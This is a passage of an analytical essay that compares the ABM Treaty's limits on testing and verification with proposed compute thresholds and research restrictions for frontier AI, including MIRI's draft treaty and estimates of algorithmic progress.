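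Gorbachev wanted both sides to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine the testing of space-based defences to laboratories. Reagan would accept the ten years but insisted on being free to do the research, development and testing that the treaty permitted under the broad reading. He complained that one word, "laboratory", was blocking the agreement. Gorbachev regarded the word as a matter of principle, and the summit ended without a deal.

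Neither position quite matched the 1972 line. Reagan's would have allowed lasers to be tested in orbit. Gorbachev's could have stopped space experiments such as Delta 181 because they took place outside a laboratory, even though they tested no component and the narrow reading allowed them.

SDI probably did not need the freedom Reagan was protecting. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that important projects required long planning, which could begin only under the broad reading. But the physicist Ashton Carter, who did a classified study of the test programme for the administration, concluded that scientists could address all the outstanding feasibility questions within the narrow one. If he was right, a laboratory rule somewhat looser than Gorbachev's would have done little to hold SDI back for several years. Reagan, however, had promised the public a working defence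 and saw any such rule as a way to kill it.

In 1987 Soviet negotiators proposed instead to limit the performance of devices that either side could test in space. This would have worked well for lasers. An important measure of a laser weapon is its brightness, the power it puts into a given cone of space, in watts per steradian. Zenith Star would have reached about 10<sup>18</sup>, and an effective defence against hardened missiles might need 10<sup>22</sup>. Civilian lasers generally need only millionths or billionths of that brightness, so negotiators could have set a limit far below the brightness of weapons without restricting civilian use.

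Infrared sensors were a harder case, because a satellite that tracks warheads needs a mirror about as large as an astronomy satellite's, and much of the difference between the two lies in detectors and computers that outsiders can't see. The United States did not accept the proposal for either kind of device.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Soviet Union was meanwhile violating another part of the treaty, its limits on the large radars used to guide missile defences. Like the Outer Space Treaty's rule on orbital weapons, Article VI restricted radars by location. It allowed new radars for detecting a missile attack only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, where they could give warning but were poorly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

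In the summer of 1983, American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty exempted. The Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987) shows that by March 1987 Reagan had reported the violation to Congress six times and the Soviet government was still denying it.

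The Soviet Union answered with complaints about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The United States said it was only modernising old stations. That was plausible, but the new radars used the technology that the treaty restricted. On a scale where 100 was the clearest violation, Rhinelander rated Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70.

In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. The next month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station had openly violated the treaty. The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the site mainly to save money, since early-warning radars in the far north-east would have cost much more.

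National technical means worked in this case, but slowly. Satellites found the radar without inspectors, probably about four years after construction began. Its position was fairly clear evidence of a breach, but because the treaty exempted radars used for space tracking, the dispute turned again to the radar's purpose. Moscow took another six years to admit the violation. The delay would have mattered more if the Soviet Union had been building the rest of a nationwide defence.

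### The speed limits of 1997

Another gap appeared in the 1990s. The treaty limited defences against *strategic* missiles, which could cross between continents, but did not limit *theatre* defences against shorter-range missiles or define a precise boundary between the two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the United States wanted advanced theatre systems that might have some theoretical ability against strategic missiles, and it sought agreements to ensure the treaty would allow them.

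In September 1997, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements. An interceptor with a top speed of 3 km per second or less would count as a theatre system, provided that nobody tested it against a target flying faster than 5 km per second or with a range of more than 3,500 km. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, but the parties could not agree that meeting them was enough to make an interceptor lawful, so each government would judge its own. The statements also banned theatre interceptors in space.

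These figures made the test for "ABM mode" more exact. A strategic warhead arrives at around 7 km per second, so observers could use radar to tell which kind of target a trial involved. They could not tell from permitted trials how well an interceptor would perform against a kind of target it had never faced. In November 2020, long after the treaty had ended, the United States used an SM-3 interceptor, originally designed for regional defence, to destroy a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. A limit on test targets would have prevented that demonstration, but the interceptor might still have had the ability to destroy such a missile.

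The 1997 statements never took effect. President Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to end the treaty rather than clarify it.

### The American withdrawal

Some American officials had disliked the treaty for years. *The Reagan Administration Posture Toward the ABM Treaty* (Hildreth, 1987) records that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress in 1982 he was "sorry to say" that the treaty did not expire. President George W. Bush's administration, which took office in 2001, said openly that its plans conflicted with the treaty instead of trying to revive the broad reading. It also said that the real danger now came from countries such as North Korea.

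The limits on testing were still having an effect in autumn 2001, when the Pentagon postponed trials in which radars built for other purposes would have tracked missile-defence targets. Burr reports that Pentagon lawyers had admitted the tests were inconsistent with Article VI. On 13 December Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not respond with a rapid build-up.

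The United States installed its first long-range interceptors in Alaska in 2004. Deploying a handful of missiles took about two years, even though the treaty no longer applied, years of development had already been done, and the missiles used a fixed land-based design of a kind the country had always been free to test.

### Space-based interceptors today

The United States is now working on the weapons that Article V kept out of orbit. They are part of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence programme, which officials expect to cost $185 billion. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) describe the interceptors as satellites that would ram missiles during launch, and model how many would be needed against different adversaries. The number needed is a central difficulty because satellites keep moving, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment.

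In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts with 12 companies, including SpaceX, Lockheed Martin and Anduril, to develop prototypes. Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had set aside $3.2 billion for the effort. The companies pay for much of the work themselves and compete for prizes at four "gates":

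1. Complete the design and test its parts.
2. Build something that can go into space.
3. Show that it works in space.
4. Show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome.

Under the ABM Treaty, the first gate would have been lawful research as long as the companies tested the parts in a laboratory. The second might also have been lawful if the finished prototype stayed indoors. The third would have been forbidden even under the broad reading, because these are interceptor missiles. The Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit the weapons, since they are not nuclear.

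By August the companies had finished the first gate, although General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, had not yet seen the results. Breaking Defense cited a Bloomberg report that flight tests would begin in 2027 and continue into 2028. The Space Force wants to show an "initial capability" in 2028, but under its plan for the competition, the first actual interceptions would take place in June 2029.

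The main restraint on the programme is now its cost. Guetlein told Congress in April that the United States would not produce the interceptors unless they could be made affordably in large numbers, according to the Washington Times (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reported that the interceptors were no longer an essential part of Golden Dome. Guetlein says he will decide on production only after the fourth gate, by which time the companies will have carried out the tests in space that the treaty was meant to prevent.

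## Limiting frontier AI by the size of training runs

The ABM Treaty drew the line at flight tests because a rival could observe them. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent is a large training run, which occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Before a run starts, engineers can also estimate its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

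A limit on training compute resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits in grams and tonnes. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, while a tonne of nerve agent is as deadly now as it was when the convention was signed in 1993.

### Thresholds in current law

Several laws already set thresholds by training compute, but none of them forbids a large run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, as the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can put a model below the threshold in the same category because of its abilities. It must also change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware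 make that necessary.

A lower compute threshold helps determine which models the Act's general-purpose rules cover. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) puts this threshold at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The legal definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

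California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU's main one. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Developers that exceed the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year must publish how they manage their models' risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its most distinctive requirement, a yearly independent audit of large developers, begins in 2028.

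A company that crosses any of these thresholds can finish the run and sell the model, as long as it meets the duties that the threshold triggers. If a legislature sets such a threshold badly, some developers file unnecessary reports or some risky models escape scrutiny for a while. A badly set ban would do much more harm, whether its threshold was too low or too high.

Legislators knew that size was an imperfect guide to risk. The text of SB 53 in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future. The first version of New York's act tried to address one such case, *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. It covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according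 to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition, given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), relies on the 10<sup>26</sup> figure.

### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would turn training compute into a prohibition, and at a much lower level:

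- **Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP**, nobody may train a model.
- **Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP**, nobody may carry out further training on a model that already exists.
- **Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP**, a developer must submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause it.
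- **Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP**, developers need no approval.

The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the ban threshold. It could also change the thresholds at short notice if there was a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council approved it.

A further rule would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 *H100-equivalents* outside monitored sites. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

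The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban's threshold a little below the training compute of good open models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers have published the weights of many of them, and no treaty could recall those weights, so the draft limits further training separately. As precedents for numerical caps, the drafters cite a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons and the 1922 naval treaty that made the great powers scrap warships.

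### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit on chips and the limits on training are meant to support each other. Suppose that each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that a training run makes use of 40 per cent of this, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Sixteen chips then perform:

16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second

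At this rate, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a hundred times as large and takes about five years.

| Training compute | Rule that uses it | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Draft agreement: approval and monitoring | 18 days | 4 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Draft agreement: ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | 33 |
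| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Draft agreement: ban on training | 5 years | About 320 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU: extra duties | 50 years | About 3,200 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California, New York and Illinois: disclosure and other duties | 500 years | About 32,000 |

The drafters make more generous assumptions about the hardware. They suppose that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast, and use half of the chips' capacity. Sixteen chips would then reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years.

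On either set of figures, someone with 16 hidden chips could easily break the monitoring rule but would need a long time to break the ban. The drafters accept this. The limit on further training is weaker, because 16 chips could reach it in six months at most. A group could also combine several small clusters. Ten sites with 16 chips each would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six months if they lost no efficiency by working together. The draft would forbid such a network by counting it as a single large cluster, but inspectors would first have to find it.

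### How better methods erode the limit

*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that let developers reach the same AI capability with less compute. The drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They take the figure from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023.

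If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, it falls a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. A model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP when the treaty begins would then need only 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen chips could train it in 18 days instead of five years, and the run would not need an inspector's approval.

A cheat could finish a training run sooner by waiting for better methods. With 16 chips and the methods available on the first day, the run would take five years. If the cheat waited 18 months, better methods would cut the training time to about 11 months, and the run would finish in less than two and a half years, including the wait.

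The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would also have to shrink the permitted clusters. At threefold progress a year, about five H100s could do the work of 16 after one year, two could do it after two years, and less than one after three. The drafters warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Hardware is also getting cheaper, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year. If that continued, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $100,000 in 2029.

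### Newer estimates of the rate

Most recent estimates are higher than a factor of three a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another study led by Ho, has a main estimate of six, but its direct comparisons between individual models vary widely.

Ho reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is a tenfold improvement each year once training after the main run is included. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and 50, and admits that his guess is partly arbitrary. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few models to compare. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill calculated that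 correcting this might reduce the growth rate to as little as a ninth of the study's estimate.

The highest estimates, in Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), measure something slightly different, namely how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average, with individual lines ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. Commenters objected that the result was sensitive to small choices, and that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 200-fold.

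| Estimated yearly improvement | Basis | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to fall to 10<sup>22</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Assumption in the draft agreement | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 2 years |
| 16 to 60 times | *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

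These differences already matter for the draft's figures, which were chosen with the methods of mid-2025 in mind. With threefold yearly progress, a run at the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in August 2025. At Ho's rate, it would match a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for extra duties.

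The catch-up rate probably overstates how fast a cheat could move beyond today's best models. Labs catch up partly through distillation, which requires a stronger model to learn from, and nobody would be training stronger models under a working ban. But a small laboratory could still distil existing large models. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute.

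Distillation also raises the question of which compute to count. The EU counts the compute that developers use to generate synthetic training data, according to the passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The draft agreement defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so a laboratory that ran an old model for months to write training material, then trained a small model on it, might have to count only the compute used to train the small model.

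### Reinforcement learning and compute spent on answers

Until about 2024, most of a model's training compute went into the first full run, called *pre-training*. Developers now also rely heavily on *reinforcement learning*, further training that makes successful attempts at practice tasks more likely. They use it to produce *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and his colleague Arden Berg estimated that, on some benchmarks, the change to reasoning models improved results about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute would have.

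Reinforcement learning can produce a better model from a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on further training of a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly rated GPT-4.5 as more capable.

A law can add the compute used in this later training to the total, as California does. The draft's separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP reflects the same concern, but it is hard to know whether that figure is low enough. Developers publish so little about the compute they use after pre-training that Ho could not find a reliable trend.

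Compute spent after training is even harder to limit by the size of a run. A user can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts, and neither adds to its training total. The drafters see this as an early sign that their approach might weaken. They focused on training because controls on how people run models would be more invasive, although the rule on clusters would at least bring large-scale use into monitored sites.

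Even that rule may miss part of the growth, because an H100-equivalent measures only operations per second. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6 times. A cluster of new chips that just meets the limit might therefore run many more agents than 16 H100s could.

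### How much compute researchers need

Researchers also need compute to find better methods, so a limit on compute might slow the progress that makes the limit less effective. Two studies of this effect seem at first to disagree.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute used in the experiments where the paper gave enough detail, and noted the capacity of the hardware. He then examined how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

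About half needed fewer than eight H100s, the result that Scher cites. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The most famous example is the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Its inventors used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in 2017, including their comparison experiments. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent use could repeat that work in under two hours.

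The draft is looser than these caps. It allows 16 unmonitored chips and any number of separate runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so its size limits would not have required approval for at least half of the innovations Barnett studied. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His figures leave out some important uses of compute. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and the first paper on a method may not test it at full size. The sample also excludes the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On the other hand, the researchers could probably have used less compute if they had needed to.

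*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at how much innovations improved efficiency. The 2024 study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from.

They began with *ablation* experiments, changing one part of a small Transformer at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

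They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. The advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

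A second scale-dependent gain, a factor of 3.7, came from Chinchilla scaling, which better balances the size of a model with the amount of training data. The remaining changes multiplied the gain by only 2.6, bringing the total to around 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88 per cent of the total.

The two studies are compatible, because a method can take little compute to invent and still bring most of its gains in large models, as the Transformer did. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, partly because the best ideas may look unremarkable in a small experiment. Many other ideas work on a small model but fail on a large one, so a researcher limited to small runs would have trouble telling which are useful.

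Their results also suggest that the threefold rate may be too high for people with very little compute. At around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, less than hardware did. If most future gains also depend on scale, a hobbyist's computer will become dangerous much later than the draft warns.

The draft's thresholds, however, are far above that level. A laboratory could run unmonitored training of just under 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, close to the size at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,000-fold, and could test many scale-dependent ideas at that size. To keep more of the slowing effect, negotiators would have to set the monitoring threshold much lower, but 16 chips can reach even 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in less than two days.

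There is also reason to be cautious about the 3,000-fold figure. Ho points out that the experiments used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a very long way. They did not test better data, which Ho thinks may account for much of recent progress, and they left out reinforcement learning. In early 2026, Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends mainly on scale.

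A size limit might restrict research more in future. Barnett found that the compute used for new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level at which the draft would ban training, and around 1,000 H100s. But that trend comes from years when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Barnett expects that researchers under a strict cap would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for methods that suit small machines, which would weaken a size limit faster than any others.

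## Limiting frontier AI research by subject and purpose

A treaty that limits only the size of training runs grows weaker as researchers find ways to do more with less compute. To prevent this, Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would restrict the research itself. None of the four arms treaties has such a rule, although Britain's first draft of the biological convention had one.

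### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII applies only to research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, which the drafters define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The article names four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed
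- ways to train a model across many scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or to get round the limits on training compute
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Chips are on the list partly because efficient ones use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre harder to find. The draft allows research on particular applications as long as it does not advance general abilities, and encourages it in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

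Legality under the biological convention depends on why someone holds an agent, whereas under Article VIII it depends mostly on what the research would lead to. A team that only wants to cure cancer could violate Article VIII by inventing a much cheaper way to train general models. Purpose still matters in marginal cases, such as the article's restriction on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits.

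The treaty's technical body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, to sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor *controlled* research and open it to the division's review. They would have to prevent *banned* research and could not assist it by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The treaty would prohibit so many kinds of assistance because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

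Article VIII would leave the division to decide which kinds of work belong in which class, and the division could also change the definition of restricted research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* explains that an Executive Council, at first consisting of the United States and China, could veto such changes and that only fundamental ones would need a formal amendment. This flexibility would help the rule keep up with a fast-moving field, whereas the chemical convention's parties took decades to list the Novichok agents. But states would have to sign without knowing exactly what research they were giving up.

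*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a much wider version of the article.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Draft accompanying the book |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Significant gains in capability, or dramatic cuts in compute | Any gain in capability, or in the efficiency of developing or using AI |
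| Approaches other than machine learning | Restricted if they would materially advance towards superintelligence | All restricted |
| Methods suited to consumer hardware | No separate rule | Restricted |
| Applied research | Free unless it advances general abilities | No exemption in the article |
| Council that approves changes | United States and China at first, by consensus | 15 states, by majority if they cannot agree |

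The wider wording is easier to apply, because a researcher only has to ask whether a method would make AI better or cheaper. But it would also restrict much harmless engineering, such as ways to run existing chatbots on less electricity. The narrower wording avoids this, but someone has to decide what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean.

### Why the drafters would restrict research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their first reason for restricting it anyway is that steady algorithmic progress makes any limit on compute less effective.

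They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size could undermine the treaty's limits with little warning. One is probably possible, because current models need far more data than a person does to learn the same things.

Finally, someone might build powerful AI with a different method that needs much less compute. The drafters mention brain-inspired methods and older approaches based on hand-written rules. This part of their case is more speculative, since they do not show that any such approach is close to working. A ban on this research would also be the hardest to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers could do it.

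The basic argument is sound, but how much research a treaty would need to restrict depends on how much its compute limits already prevent. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that a cap on training compute would by itself stop some of this research. Barnett's results suggest that the cap would miss a great deal of it, so Article VIII would have to restrict more.

### The "born secret" rule for nuclear data

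The drafters' main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the law's rules to a voluntary effort by physicists. In 1939 Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission, and by June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing such papers before publication. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had concluded from a faulty measurement that it would not, so they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough.

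This is good evidence that secrecy can slow a rival when only a few people have the knowledge. But the physicists restricted only publication, and American research on graphite reactors continued.

After the war, Congress tried to separate science from weapons. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two, and the final Act controlled nearly all information about atomic energy. Any data on making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using it to generate power became *Restricted Data* as soon as somebody thought of it. Officials did not have to classify it, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified".

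The rule applies to private citizens too. In theory, a physicist with no security clearance could make a discovery at home and have no right to possess the notes. In practice, the government has usually asked for cooperation. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb at the government's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, four companies stopped their research on uranium centrifuges when officials asked them to.

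The government has gone to court against an unwilling private party only once. In 1979 it obtained an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Under regulations from 1998, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary must personally decide whether privately produced information is Restricted Data. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a way to enrich uranium with lasers.

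The precedent shows that a democracy can keep a broad rule on dangerous knowledge for 80 years. However, it supports Article VIII less than the drafters suggest. The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to people without clearance but does not forbid producing it, so a ban on research goes further. Nuclear secrecy was also not the only barrier to building a bomb, since someone who learned how still needed uranium or plutonium. The nearest equivalent for AI is control of chips, but better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

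Congress relaxed the rules in 1954, largely because American companies wanted to build power stations. AI companies already have far more customers than the nuclear industry had then, so pressure to relax a research ban would probably come sooner.

### Four test cases

Suppose a university group finds a method that halves the compute needed to train a language model, and its only purpose is to save money. The method would work just as well for someone building a dangerous system. It is unclear whether a halving is "dramatic". The drafters assume threefold progress a year, which makes a halving worth about seven and a half months of progress. But ten separate halvings, if they all worked together, would cut the compute by a factor of 1,024. A model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the draft's upper limit, would then take about 10<sup>21</sup>, which needs no approval. The division would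 have to restrict improvements that are harmless one at a time or accept that they will add up. It would also have to judge them early, from small experiments in which an important method can look minor.

**Interpretability research that improves models.** *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It could help people detect a model that is deceiving them, and most safety researchers would want it to continue. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier passage like the current one and copy what came next. Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues used tasks based on this finding to work out why a rival design was worse at language, and built a new component to fix the problem. A small model combining this component with two ordinary Transformer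 layers predicted text slightly better than a standard Transformer.

Article VIII could treat these two projects differently. The first explained how existing models work, and the second used that explanation to build a better model. The controlled class would suit the first project, since the scientists could continue while the division considered whether to publish the results. A drawback is that other safety researchers would also have to wait for the results.

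**Safety training can make a model more useful.** *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how researchers at OpenAI made GPT-3 more helpful, truthful and harmless. People ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained it to give answers that people would rank highly. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

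The drafters could fairly reply that this training made existing abilities easier to use and did not move the model towards superintelligence. But developers later used the same general technique, reinforcement learning, to produce reasoning models that solve much harder problems. A reviewer in 2022 would have had good reason to approve the work and little chance of foreseeing this. The draft's size limits would not have helped either, because the extra training of the largest model took about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than 2 per cent of the compute for the original GPT-3 and below the level that needs approval.

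**A medical model built with general methods.** A hospital is clearly free to train an existing model on X-rays using well-known methods if it stays within the compute limits. That changes if its engineers invent a way to learn from very few patient records, because the same method might work for any kind of data. In 2023 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft found a way of prompting GPT-4 that let it beat specialised medical models on exam questions without further training. The same prompting method also improved GPT-4's results in subjects such as law, accounting and engineering.

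The draft is inconsistent about prompting. The first item in Article VIII covers methods for training general-purpose systems, but the drafters' notes say the ban should also cover better ways of running them. The draft accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expressly excludes prompting from its definition of frontier methods. A developer who could not train a better model would have a strong incentive to work on prompting instead.

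### How far safety and capability research can be separated

The treaty depends on separating *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, from capability research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research has been succeeding for years, so it would have to continue while capability research stopped. However, Article VIII exempts applied research but not safety research. The treaty's technical body could authorise some special training runs for narrow safety purposes, but a safety project that advanced general abilities would still come under the article.

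Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared many models' scores on safety tests with a general capability score based on standard tests. On many of the safety tests, more capable models did better, so a developer could report progress on safety without having done any safety work. But resistance to some deliberate attacks was only weakly related to capability, and more capable models had more of the knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

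These correlations show that some safety goals are distinct enough to study separately. They do not show what any particular research project contributed, because the models differed in size, data and training.

Research on safety training can raise or lower a model's general ability, depending on the model and the method. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness improved large models on almost all the language tests they tried, but made small models worse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them safer but worse at reasoning.

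It is therefore unwise to classify projects by topic alone. An inspector could learn more by testing a model's general abilities before and after the safety work, which is feasible when the project uses an existing model. But by the second test, the researchers would already know the method. Projects that only test models for dangerous behaviour, or measure how easily someone can trick them, are easier to approve in advance because they need not produce a better model.

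### The dispute over AI and code-breaking

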